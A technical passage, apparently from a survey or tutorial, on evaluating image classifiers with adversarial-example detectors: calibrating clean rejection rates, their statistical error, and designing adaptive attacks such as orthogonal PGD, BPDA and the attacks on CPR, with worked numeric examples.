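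For example, Stutz and colleagues set CCAT's threshold on CIFAR-10 to reject at most 1% of the images it classifies correctly. CCAT's clean error was 10.1% without the threshold and 6.7% among the images accepted with it. If the threshold rejected exactly 1% of the correctly classified test images, about 89.0% of all test images were accepted and correct. Those made up 93.3% of the accepted images, so CCAT accepted about 95.4% of the test set and rejected 4.6%. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of 2.3% for an adversarially trained network in the same comparison (trained on half clean and half attacked images). Most of CCAT's extra rejections were images it would have misclassified, which is desirable, but the two systems still rejected different shares of clean images.

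The choice between the two accuracies matters even more because the accuracy without a detector, 92.0%, lies between them. Reporting only 92.6% suggests that the detector improved the system on clean data, while reporting only 88.0% suggests that it did serious harm. Condessa and colleagues propose a measure called classification quality, the fraction of inputs that are either classified correctly and accepted or misclassified and rejected. For the invented system this is (880 + 10) / 1,000 = 89.0%, compared with 92.0% without a detector.

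They also propose measuring how well the detector picks out errors by dividing the ratio of wrong to right classifications among rejected images by the same ratio among all images. For the invented detector, these ratios are 10 to 40 and 80 to 920, which gives about 2.9. Random rejection would give about 1, so this detector picks out errors better than chance.

### True positives and false positives

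Many papers report these rates using terms from medical testing, but they define a "positive" differently. For Stutz and colleagues, a positive is a clean image that the classifier gets right. Their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those images that the system keeps, and their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of attacked images that get past the threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, as well as Yun and colleagues, treat an attack as the positive.

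| What happens | Stutz and colleagues | Vashagh and Razavi-Far; Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts a clean image | TPR | 1 − FPR |
| The system rejects a clean image | 1 − TPR | FPR |
| The system rejects an attacked image | 1 − FPR | TPR |
| The system accepts an attacked image | FPR | 1 − TPR |

"99% TPR" in the CCAT paper therefore means that the system rejects 1% of clean images, while in a detector paper it would mean that the system catches 99% of attacks. Even after converting between the two definitions, the figures may not match, because Stutz and colleagues exclude clean images that the classifier gets wrong and Yun and colleagues include them. At the same threshold, the invented system has a TPR of 95.7% in the CCAT paper's terms and an FPR of 5.0% in a detector paper's terms. Writing "rejects 5.0% of all clean images" is safer than using either abbreviation.

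### The rates that papers choose, and how accurately they hit them

Stutz and colleagues chose 1% because they consider it unacceptable to reject a significant fraction of correctly classified clean images. Their supplement adds results at 2% and 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a target of 2%. Its detector, SAEgis, works on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. It counts how many attack-associated internal features an image activates.

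| Work | Data | Target | Images counted | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Correctly classified | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 1% | Correctly classified | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 5% | Correctly classified | 1,000 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 5% | All clean, by predicted class | 15% of the training set |
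| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | Natural and medical images | 2% | All clean | 100 |

There is no single right value. A tolerance of 5% may be fine where a person can glance at each rejected image, and far too high for a gate that thousands of people pass through every day. But the tolerance does need enough held-out images to support it. If the true rejection rate is $p$, the standard error of a rate estimated on $n$ images is

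$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 1% rejection rate measured on 1,000 clean images, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. The threshold depends on the ten or so most suspicious images, and a different draw of 1,000 would have moved it. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.4% to 1.6%, so the true rates of two defences that both claim 1% could differ by a factor of two or more. At a 5% rate, the standard error is larger, at 0.69 points, but smaller relative to the rate. Reducing the standard error at 1% to 0.1 points would take about 9,900 images.

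SAEgis sets its threshold for a 2% false-rejection rate using only 100 held-out images, so about two images determine the threshold and the rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. The paper says its procedure ensures that at most 2% of clean samples are falsely flagged, but this holds only for the 100 images used to set the threshold. The precision and recall figures imply that, even on new images from the same dataset, SAEgis flagged as many as 5 out of 100 clean images and one of the comparison detectors flagged 7.

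Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves fewer held-out images for each one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do this so that most rejections don't fall on classes with naturally higher scores, and they use a common threshold when fewer than 20 held-out images receive a given label. With 20 images and a 5% target, the standard error of the rejection rate is 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the target. But errors in different classes partly cancel out in the overall rate, which on clean test images was 5.55% for CIFAR-10, 5.13% for SVHN and 5.32% for STL-10 (another set of photographs), averaged over three training runs.

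Chen and colleagues set CCAT's threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified clean images, but it rejected 1.82% of clean MNIST test images, which looks like a larger miss. Part of the gap may arise because the 1.82% also includes misclassified images. However, Stutz and colleagues' version of the network misclassified only 0.3% of MNIST test images. If the retrained network was similar, at least 1.5% of all test images were correctly classified but rejected. That is still within two standard errors of the target, so chance is a plausible explanation.

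A larger test set gives a better estimate of this error but doesn't remove it, because the threshold is fixed using the held-out images. The evaluator should report both the target rejection rate and the rate measured on the clean test images, and should not adjust the threshold if the two differ.

### Calibration mistakes and their signs

A threshold chosen to best separate clean images from a set of attacked ones suits the attack that produced that set, but a real attacker can use a different one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* calibrates on clean data alone because nobody knows in advance what attacks a deployed system will face. A paper may have tuned its threshold to particular attacks if it picks the point of highest accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked images, or if its clean rejection rate changes from one attack to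 the next while the detector stays the same.

SAEgis still uses attacked images to select its features, and features selected using one attack can work poorly against another. A version that reads a single layer caught 95 of 100 images perturbed with M-Attack, a recent method, when its features were selected using M-Attack examples, but only 35 when they were selected using examples from an older attack. Calibration on clean data kept clean rejections roughly constant, going from 1 to 3 out of 100, but it could not improve the detection of attacks.

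The reported rejection rate can also show that the threshold was tuned on the test set. A threshold set on held-out images will nearly always miss its target slightly, as the 5.55%, 5.13% and 5.32% above do. If a paper reports exactly 500 rejections among 10,000 clean test images, the threshold was probably set on those same images. This alone does little harm when the test set is large. Trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the best robust accuracy under attack is much worse, because the final figure then includes some luck. An oddly specific target such as 3.7%, or a target that varies between datasets with no reason given, is a warning sign.

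Papers also compare defences at different clean rejection rates. The usual sign is a table of robustness figures with no column for clean rejections. Yun and colleagues' figures of 33.7% and 80.8% come from the same detector at different clean rejection rates, but without those rates they would look like results from a weak defence and a strong one. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the same target clean rejection rate for every baseline on a given dataset.

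Condessa and colleagues work out when one detector is better than another regardless of the penalty for a rejection, provided that both use the same classifier and a rejection is never penalised more than an error. The simplest case is when both reject the same number of images. If a rival to the invented detector also rejected 50 clean images but the classifier had misclassified 20 of them, the system would keep 890 correct answers instead of 880 and accept ten fewer wrong ones. If both detectors keep the same number of correct answers, the one that rejects more images is better, and if both accept the same number of errors, the one that rejects fewer is better. In other cases the answer may depend on the penalty. Many defences also retrain the classifier, so a fair comparison has to report clean accuracy even when the rejection rates are equal.

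### Rejections of harmless but unfamiliar images

A threshold controls the rejection rate only for images like those used to set it. Deployed systems also receive photographs that are noisy, compressed or taken with a different camera, and a detector may wrongly flag these as attacks. Yun and colleagues tested this with random noise. At strengths of 4/255 and 8/255, their detector's rejection rate stayed close to its target. At 32/255, it rose to 17.5% with a 5% target and to 12.4% with a 1% target. At a rate of 17.5%, the invented system would reject about 175 of its 1,000 images with no attacker present.

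Compression can have a much larger effect. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector for images perturbed to fool deepfake detectors. In development, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unperturbed fakes. On a test set of 24,404 images meant to resemble deployment, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of those with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or above, and 87.2% of those below 50. Strongly compressed images are common online, so this detector would be unusable there without a new threshold, and might remain unusable with one.

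A change of subject matter can disrupt a threshold just as much. Some SAEgis experiments set up detectors on medical images and then test them on ordinary photographs. The precision and recall figures imply that in one such test, a simple comparison detector that works directly on the network's internal activations rejected all 100 clean photographs. The full version of SAEgis, which combines three layers, rejected up to 22 of 100, against a target of 2%. The paper explains that clean images from an unfamiliar source can activate more of the attack-related features, so a threshold set on the old images is too low for the new ones.

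The scores can also shift the other way. PIP, a third detector in the same comparison, rejected only about 2 of 100 clean photographs after the same switch from medical images to photographs, but in one test it caught 28 of 100 attacked ones. A low rejection rate on clean, unfamiliar images is therefore reassuring only if the detector still catches attacks on such images.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) concludes that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. It lists blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression in its benchmark, but the supporting table covers only Gaussian noise, with a detection accuracy of 96.4%. If that test used equal numbers of noisy and attacked images, which would fit the published precision and recall, the detector flagged about 3% of the noisy ones. This is a good result for noise, but the other corruptions need to be measured separately,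 because the deepfake detector had trouble with compression.

An error rate among accepted images can't replace this measurement. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues report an error of 8.5% for CCAT and 12.3% for a normally trained network, both with rejection. As with attacked images, these errors mean little without the coverage. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a detector trained on simulated physics events kept about 80% of clean events at high thresholds and flagged some real events as adversarial. The paper presents this as holding up well, but keeping 80% would mean a clean rejection rate of around 20%, several times what the image papers allow.

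An evaluator can check for the problem with little compute by running the frozen system on corrupted copies of the test images and on clean images from another source, then reporting each rejection rate beside the rate on the original test images. If the rates are too high, the developer can recalibrate on a wider range of clean images. *USAD* (2026), whose detector judges whole batches rather than single images, tries this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. It resets the threshold so that the detector flags only 1%, 3% or 5% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, then measures how many attacked batches the detector still catches. Loosening the threshold this way lets more attacks through, so the old robustness figures no longer apply and the evaluator has to rerun the attack.

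## Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An evaluator who attacks only the classifier could report a robust accuracy with detection of 84% for the invented system, when the true figure is 62%. The system classifies 880 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attacker can cause an accepted error on 260 of those 880. Suppose a fixed attack, which does not use the detector, finds only 40 of the 260. The evaluator then counts 840 images as robust instead of 620. The attack may have changed the label on many of the other 220 images, but it ended on perturbed copies that the detector rejects, and its loss had no term to steer it towards copies that the detector accepts.

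An adaptive attack takes the detector into account. The evaluator knows the threshold and the weights of both the classifier and the detector, so the search for adversarial inputs can use the whole system. The hard part is writing a loss that improves only when the attack gets closer to its goal.

### Accepted errors and forced rejections need separate searches

An attack that aims for an accepted error has to change the predicted label and keep the detector's score below the threshold, while one that aims for a rejection only has to push the score above it. A single run can't do both well because the goals conflict. Against a confidence threshold, for example, the first attack has to raise the probability of a wrong class, and the second has to lower the probability of every class that might win.

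The scoring rule determines which searches the evaluator needs. The accepted-error rate and the robust error with detection require only a search for accepted errors and a run on the clean images. The standard robust error and the fixed-cost loss also require a search for forced rejections. In the invented system, a perfect search for accepted errors finds them on 360 images. The system rejects 20 of the remaining 640 images when they are clean, so the search for forced rejections runs on the other 620 and should find 200.

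The compromise that counts rejections as errors only near the clean image also needs both searches. Chen and colleagues search for accepted errors within the full budget ε and for rejections within the smaller budget αε.

### Treating "detected" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, combined a classifier and a separate detector into one function, so that an existing attack on classifiers would work on the pair. Their construction uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$ out of $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the input. The combined function $G$ has $N + 1$ outputs. The first $N$ are the classifier's own logits, unchanged, and the last one stands for "detected":

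$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(1 + Z_D(x)\right)\,\max_{1 \le j \le N} Z_F(x)_j$$

If the classifier's largest logit is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is larger than every class logit, so $G$ outputs "detected". If the detector's score is −0.25, the extra output is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is less than 8, so $G$ outputs the classifier's label. This works only if the largest logit is positive. If it isn't, the evaluator can add the same constant to all the logits, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

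The attack then looks for the smallest perturbation that makes $G$ output a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

The loss $\ell$ stops falling once the output for class $t$ exceeds every other output, including "detected", by a margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances keeping the perturbation small against making it succeed, and the attack finds $c$ by trial. To measure robustness at a fixed budget ε, the evaluator counts the images whose smallest successful perturbation is within ε. Setting $t = N + 1$ makes the same attack search for perturbations that force a rejection.

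On MNIST, this attack evaded a separate detector network every time. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for attacking the classifier alone. The construction is unnecessary for a network that already has a reject class. To attack such a network, Chen and colleagues raise the probability of a wrong class to cause an accepted error and the probability of the reject class to force a rejection.

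The construction also worked poorly when Carlini and Wagner tried it on a detector that runs the classifier many times with random units switched off (dropout) and rejects the input if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the different scales of the quantities in $G$. The detector measures variation in probabilities, which can span several orders of magnitude, while logits usually span about one order of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

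They then dropped the combined function and sampled a set of fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off. The new loss added up the ordinary attack loss over all the copies. An image that every copy assigns to the same wrong class produces little variation, so it passes the detector even though the loss has no separate term for the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at the first attack would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well.

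### Adding the two losses together

A more common approach is to add a loss for the detector to the loss for the classifier:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Here $L$ is low when the classifier assigns the image to the target class $t$. The term $g$ is the detector's score minus its threshold, so the system accepts the image when $g$ is negative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts.

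Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this search often stalls. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack keeps lowering $g$ long after the detector has accepted the image, while the label stays correct. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, while the detector still rejects the image. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited budget to satisfy one condition by a wide margin while the other still fails. In both cases, the sum can have a good value even though the attack has failed.

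Trying many values of $\lambda$ helps, but the gradients change as the search alters the image, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

Carlini and Wagner reduced the problem in two ways when they attacked a detector that compares an image's internal representation with those of training images. They set the detector's loss to zero once the image looked at least as typical as the median training image, so making it look more typical did not lower the loss further. They also searched in two phases, first fooling the classifier alone, then starting from that result and adding the detector's loss. This let them use a different constant $c$ in each phase.

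### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues dispense with $\lambda$. Their selective attack checks the current label before each step and follows only one gradient:

$$d = \begin{cases} \nabla L & \text{if the label is not yet } t \\ \nabla g & \text{if the label is } t \end{cases}$$

The attack then moves a small distance against $d$. Each step targets the classifier if the input does not have a label the attacker wants, and the detector if it does. However, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that improves one loss worsens the other, and the search can alternate between them without making progress.

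Their orthogonal attack removes the conflicting part of each step. When it is working on the classifier, it subtracts from $\nabla L$ the part that lies along $\nabla g$, and it does the reverse when it is working on the detector:

$$d_L = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g, \qquad d_g = \nabla g - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L$$

The paper writes its projection with the gradients in the opposite order from the usual notation. Implementing that line literally gives a step parallel to $\nabla L$, which does not protect the detector's loss. The formulas above achieve the paper's stated aim.

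An image with only two pixels is enough to see the difference. Suppose that at the current point

$$\nabla L = (4, 2), \qquad \nabla g = (-6, 2)$$

The dot product is 4 × (−6) + 2 × 2 = −20, and the negative sign means that the goals conflict. The squared lengths are 20 for $\nabla L$ and 40 for $\nabla g$. The orthogonal direction for the classifier is therefore

$$d_L = (4, 2) + \tfrac{20}{40}(-6, 2) = (1, 3)$$

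Its dot product with $\nabla g$ is −6 + 6 = 0, as intended. The same calculation for the detector gives $d_g = (-6, 2) + (4, 2) = (-2, 4)$. With a step size of 0.1, and assuming that both losses are close to linear over such a short distance, the possible moves have these effects:

| Rule | Move | Change in $L$ | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on the classifier's loss only | (−0.4, −0.2) | −2 | +2 |
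| Step on the detector's loss only | (0.6, −0.2) | +2 | −4 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | +2 | −6 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.75 | (0.05, −0.35) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Orthogonal step on the classifier's loss | (−0.1, −0.3) | −1 | 0 |
| Orthogonal step on the detector's loss | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | −2 |

A selective attack that takes one step of each kind lowers $L$ by 2 and then raises it by 2, so it makes no progress on the label. Two orthogonal steps lower $L$ by 1 and $g$ by 2. A step on the weighted sum with λ = 2 raises $L$ even though the total falls. Only values of λ between 0.5 and 1 lower both $L$ and $g$ here, and this range will differ at the next point.

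The orthogonal step on the classifier's loss is the weighted sum with λ = 0.5. The method amounts to recalculating the weight at every step so that the loss it isn't optimizing stays constant.

This protection has limits. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the orthogonal step is zero and the attack stops. PGD for an ℓ∞ budget usually moves by the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign after the projection undoes the projection. In the example, the sign of (1, 3) is (1, 1). Its dot product with $\nabla g$ is −4, so the move would raise the detector's score again. Clipping the image back into the budget can have a similar effect.

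Neither rule was always better in Bryniarski and colleagues' experiments. With a budget of 0.01 and a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of images against a detector that reads the classifier's dense layers, and the orthogonal attack on only 37.4%. Against a detector that plants easy-to-find perturbations as traps, at a 50% clean rejection rate, the orthogonal attack reached 93% and the selective one 50.5%. Running both takes little compute. Both attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class per image. In a robust accuracy evaluation, the attacker can aim for any wrong class, so the same methods should find more accepted errors.

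### Aiming at confidence, and at each wrong class in turn

When the detector is a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, an attack on both needs only one loss term. Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT by maximising the highest probability of any wrong class. If that probability is above both one half and the threshold, the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. The loss doesn't depend on the threshold, so one run can be used for many thresholds.

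But the wrong class with the highest probability may change during the search. Each gradient step aims to raise the probability of whichever wrong class is currently highest, even if that probability can't reach the threshold within the budget and another class's could. Chen and colleagues instead run a separate search for each wrong class $j$, maximising $\log h_j(x')$, where $h_j$ is the probability of that class. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image instead of one. CCAT was less robust to their attack than to the original kind, but they also tried several step sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

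Searching class by class helps even more when every class has its own detector, as in Yin and colleagues' system. Their own adaptive attack first changed the classifier's label and then maximised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that this wastes effort, since only the detector for the class the classifier proposes can reject the image. If the classifier says "dog", for example, raising the "truck" detector's score doesn't help the attacker get past the "dog" detector.

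They replaced the loss with one that has a fixed target class $t$, where $z_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$ and $h_t$ now stands for the score from class $t$'s detector, with a high score meaning acceptance:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z(x')_t - \max_{i \neq t} z(x')_i & \text{if this margin is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack maximises this loss. It raises the margin until it is slightly larger than the classifier needs to output $t$, then targets only the detector for $t$. It runs 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and keeps the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the system's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

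Another version of Yin and colleagues' system has no separate classifier and outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score. Their attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 2 and 1. A perturbation that raises all three scores by 10 raises the loss from 2 to 12, but the true class still has the highest score. So even a perfect search could maximise the loss without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. An evaluator should check a proposed loss for such cases before running the attack.

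Sometimes high confidence is itself suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. Ordinary PGD produces wrong labels with unusually high confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop unusually close to the boundary between two classes. The detector can spot both. They instead chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised the difference between the two sets of logits:

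$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

One attack changes an image until its logits match those of an ordinary clean image, which also gives it an ordinary level of confidence. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector flagged only 17% of the attacked images in the simpler version and 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. However, matching another image's logits is hard when the classifier was adversarially trained, so the attack may not work on the strongest classifiers.

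### When the detector has no usable gradient

Some detectors contain steps that gradients can't pass through. If a detector rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The detector can then look robust even if another search method would break it.

The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real detector to compute the output, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that gives similar values. For rounding, that function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but often points in a useful direction.

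The attack's quality depends on the replacement's quality. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector that rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of values occurs. They wrote a differentiable version of the counting and replaced the detector's decision rule with a small neural network trained on the same counts. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against detection based on these counts than against the detector as published.

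With a randomised detector, the gradient from one run of the detector may not be valid for the next. An attacker can address this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step. Restarting the attack many times does not replace averaging if every restart follows unstable gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues added averaging to their logit-matching attack, the detector caught none of the attacked images.

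If the gradients are useless even after averaging, an attack can estimate how to change the input from the system's scores on many slightly different inputs, or search using only its final outputs. These methods need far more queries. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying them whenever a defence's design makes gradients unreliable.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

CPR, the defence that Chen and colleagues built, is a demanding test for an attack because its detector is itself a PGD search. Given an input $x$, the system notes the predicted label $\hat{y}(x)$. It then takes $m$ small steps that lower the probability of that label, staying within a radius $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ of $x$, and arrives at a point $T(x)$. If the label at $T(x)$ is different, the system rejects the input:

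$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{y}(x) & \text{if } \hat{y}(T(x)) = \hat{y}(x) \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On CIFAR-10, the system takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. The search has no random start, so an attacker can calculate $T(x)$ exactly.

The rule rejects inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes. If the internal search were perfect, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 who wants an accepted error would have to cross the boundary and go at least 1.4/255 beyond it, so the boundary would have to lie within 6.6/255 of the clean image. An attacker with the same budget who wants a rejection would only have to get within 1.4/255 of the boundary, which could therefore be up to 9.4/255 away. CPR thus makes accepted errors harder to cause and forced rejections easier. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. In practice, a ten-step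 search can miss a nearby change of label, and an attacker can look for places where that happens.

Two attacks are designed to cause accepted errors and three to force rejections. In the table, $h_j(z)$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$ at a candidate image $z$, and $h_{\max}(z)$ is the largest of these probabilities across all classes.

| Goal | Attack | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
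| Accepted error | High confidence | $\log h_j(z)$ |
| Accepted error | Consistent high confidence | $\log h_j(z) + \log h_j(T(z))$ |
| Forced rejection | Low confidence | $-\log h_{\max}(z)$ |
| Forced rejection | Consistent low confidence | $-\log h_{\max}(z) - \log h_{\max}(T(z))$ |
| Forced rejection | Prediction disagreement | $\log h_j(z) - \log h_j(T(z))$ |

The high-confidence attack does not account for the consistency check, because a short search is unlikely to overturn a wrong label with very high confidence. The consistent version also requires the same wrong label at $T(z)$. Both attacks run once for each wrong class. The low-confidence attack tries to force a rejection by searching for an image on which the classifier has little confidence in its label, so that the check easily changes the label.

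The attacks that include $T(z)$ have to get a gradient through a ten-step search, and $T$ has no simple formula to differentiate. Chen and colleagues use BPDA. Since $T(z)$ is always close to $z$, they treat $T$ as the identity when they compute the gradient. For any loss $\ell$, they use

$$\nabla_z\, \ell(T(z)) \approx \nabla_u\, \ell(u)\big|_{u = T(z)}$$

The attack calculates the real $T(z)$, takes the gradient there, and applies it to $z$. This takes a lot of compute. Each run has 200 steps, and the attack tries five random starts and three step sizes for each of nine wrong classes, which makes 27,000 steps per image. On CIFAR-10, each of these steps contains another search of ten steps.

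They measured each attack separately and used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers without a detector, as the fixed attack. The next table gives robust accuracy with detection, in percent, for networks that added CPR to either ordinary adversarial training or a variant called TRADES. The budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Data and training | AutoAttack | High confidence | Consistent high confidence | All attacks, worst result per image |
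|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 55.8 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.1 |

On SVHN with TRADES, AutoAttack alone gives a result of 71.1%, while the strongest adaptive attack lowers it to 62.9%. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, the drop is smaller, from 60.7% to 57.4%. Most of the adaptive attack's advantage on these two datasets comes from aiming for high confidence. Attacking the consistency check as well lowers the result by less than one percentage point. Attacking the check matters more on MNIST, perhaps because the check there covers a radius of 0.1, a third of the attacker's budget, compared with less than a fifth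 on CIFAR-10.

The attacks that force rejections rank differently. The figures below give the standard robust accuracy, where a rejection anywhere within the budget counts as a failure. For each figure, Chen and colleagues combined the named attack with all their searches for accepted errors.

| Data and training | Low confidence | Consistent low confidence | Prediction disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
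| MNIST, adversarial training | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 42.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

The simplest attack is the strongest on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It uses exact gradients, while the other two depend on the approximation for $T$. The loss for prediction disagreement is also inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. An image whose label has a probability of 0.99 at $z$ and 0.60 at $T(z)$ scores higher than one whose probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Yet the first image keeps its label and the system accepts it, while in the second another class can easily become the most probable and cause a rejection.

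On MNIST, the ranking of the three attacks depends on the training method. Prediction disagreement is the weakest on the adversarially trained network, leaving 65.8%, and the strongest on the TRADES network, leaving 0.4%. Choosing a single attack based on its results on one network would therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the other.

### Taking the worst result for each image

Since no attack is always the strongest, Chen and colleagues run all of them and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. This is stricter than reporting the lowest score among the attacks. Suppose one attack on the invented system finds 150 of the 260 accepted errors, another finds 140, and 90 images are in both sets. Separately, the attacks give robust accuracies with detection of 73% and 74%. Together they find accepted errors on 200 different images, so the system's robust accuracy with detection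 is at most 68%.

The stricter count follows from the definition of robust accuracy, under which an image counts as a failure if any perturbation within the budget makes the system fail on it. A real attacker can choose a different method for each image, but the lowest average score describes an attacker who has to use the same one every time. In CPR's results on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, combining the attacks lowers the score from 57.4% to 56.7%. The difference is small because the attacks mostly succeeded on the same images, but they may all have missed other accepted errors.

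The evaluator must run all the attacks against the same frozen system, with the same threshold and budget. The evaluator should also test every candidate on that system, instead of only the one with the best loss. Chen and colleagues' rule for choosing among target classes keeps the candidate with the highest loss, which can discard a success. Suppose that one candidate gives its wrong class a probability of 0.95 at $z$ but 0.40 at $T(z)$, where another class has 0.50, so CPR rejects it. A second candidate gives its wrong class probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, and CPR accepts it. The rule keeps the first candidate, whose consistent high-confidence loss is higher because 0.95 × 0.40 is more than 0.60 × 0.55.

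Repeated attacks on a randomised system may succeed by luck. Tramèr and colleagues found one randomised classifier that mislabelled unperturbed test images 5–10% of the time. If the evaluator counts any single success among hundreds of attempts, such a system will seem to have no robustness. That may be fair if an attacker can resubmit an image without limit. Otherwise the evaluator should retest each perturbation the attack finds, using fresh random draws.

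### Checks that reveal a weak attack

An attack's success rate should approach 100% as ε grows. Tramèr and colleagues point to an evaluation whose attacks didn't reduce a classifier's accuracy on MNIST to zero even at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, which the classifier can label correctly for at most one class. If most answers stay correct, the attack has missed perturbations that exist.

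A reject option complicates this check slightly because the system may reasonably reject uniform grey. An accepted error exists once the budget is large enough to turn the original image into one that the system accepts and assigns to a class that is wrong for the original. This is always possible at ε = 1 in ℓ∞, provided that such an image exists. The evaluator can get a tighter limit by setting the budget to the distance to the nearest such image in the test set. If the attack fails at that budget, it is too weak. The distance to the nearest rejected image gives the same kind of limit for forced rejections.

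This check would be useful for CPR on MNIST. With adversarial training, its robust accuracy with detection was still 90.4% at ε = 0.4, the largest budget in the published results. Attack success rates at larger budgets would help show whether the attacks can defeat the defence at all.

Once an attack has run for long enough, more steps and more random starts should make little difference. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked Yin and colleagues' system, doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered the robust accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They criticise another evaluation for using only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, because restarts alone can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. If doubling the steps on the invented system raises the number of accepted errors found from 210 to 212, the search has probably run for long enough, but if the number rises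 to 240, the evaluator should keep searching.

However, this check can't detect that an attack is optimizing the wrong loss. The fixed attack that found 40 of the 260 errors might still find only 40 after a million steps.

Comparing the joint attack with a simpler one helps show whether it is working. A joint attack uses more information about the system, so if it finds fewer accepted errors than an attack on the classifier alone, something is wrong with its loss or its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues saw this when evaluating a defence that reconstructs images from randomly chosen pixels, where two custom attacks did worse than PGD with BPDA. CPR's more elaborate rejection attacks are also weaker than the simple one on CIFAR-10, leaving robustness at 48.3% and 48.5%, compared with 44.4%. This doesn't affect the final result, because the set of attacks includes the simple one.

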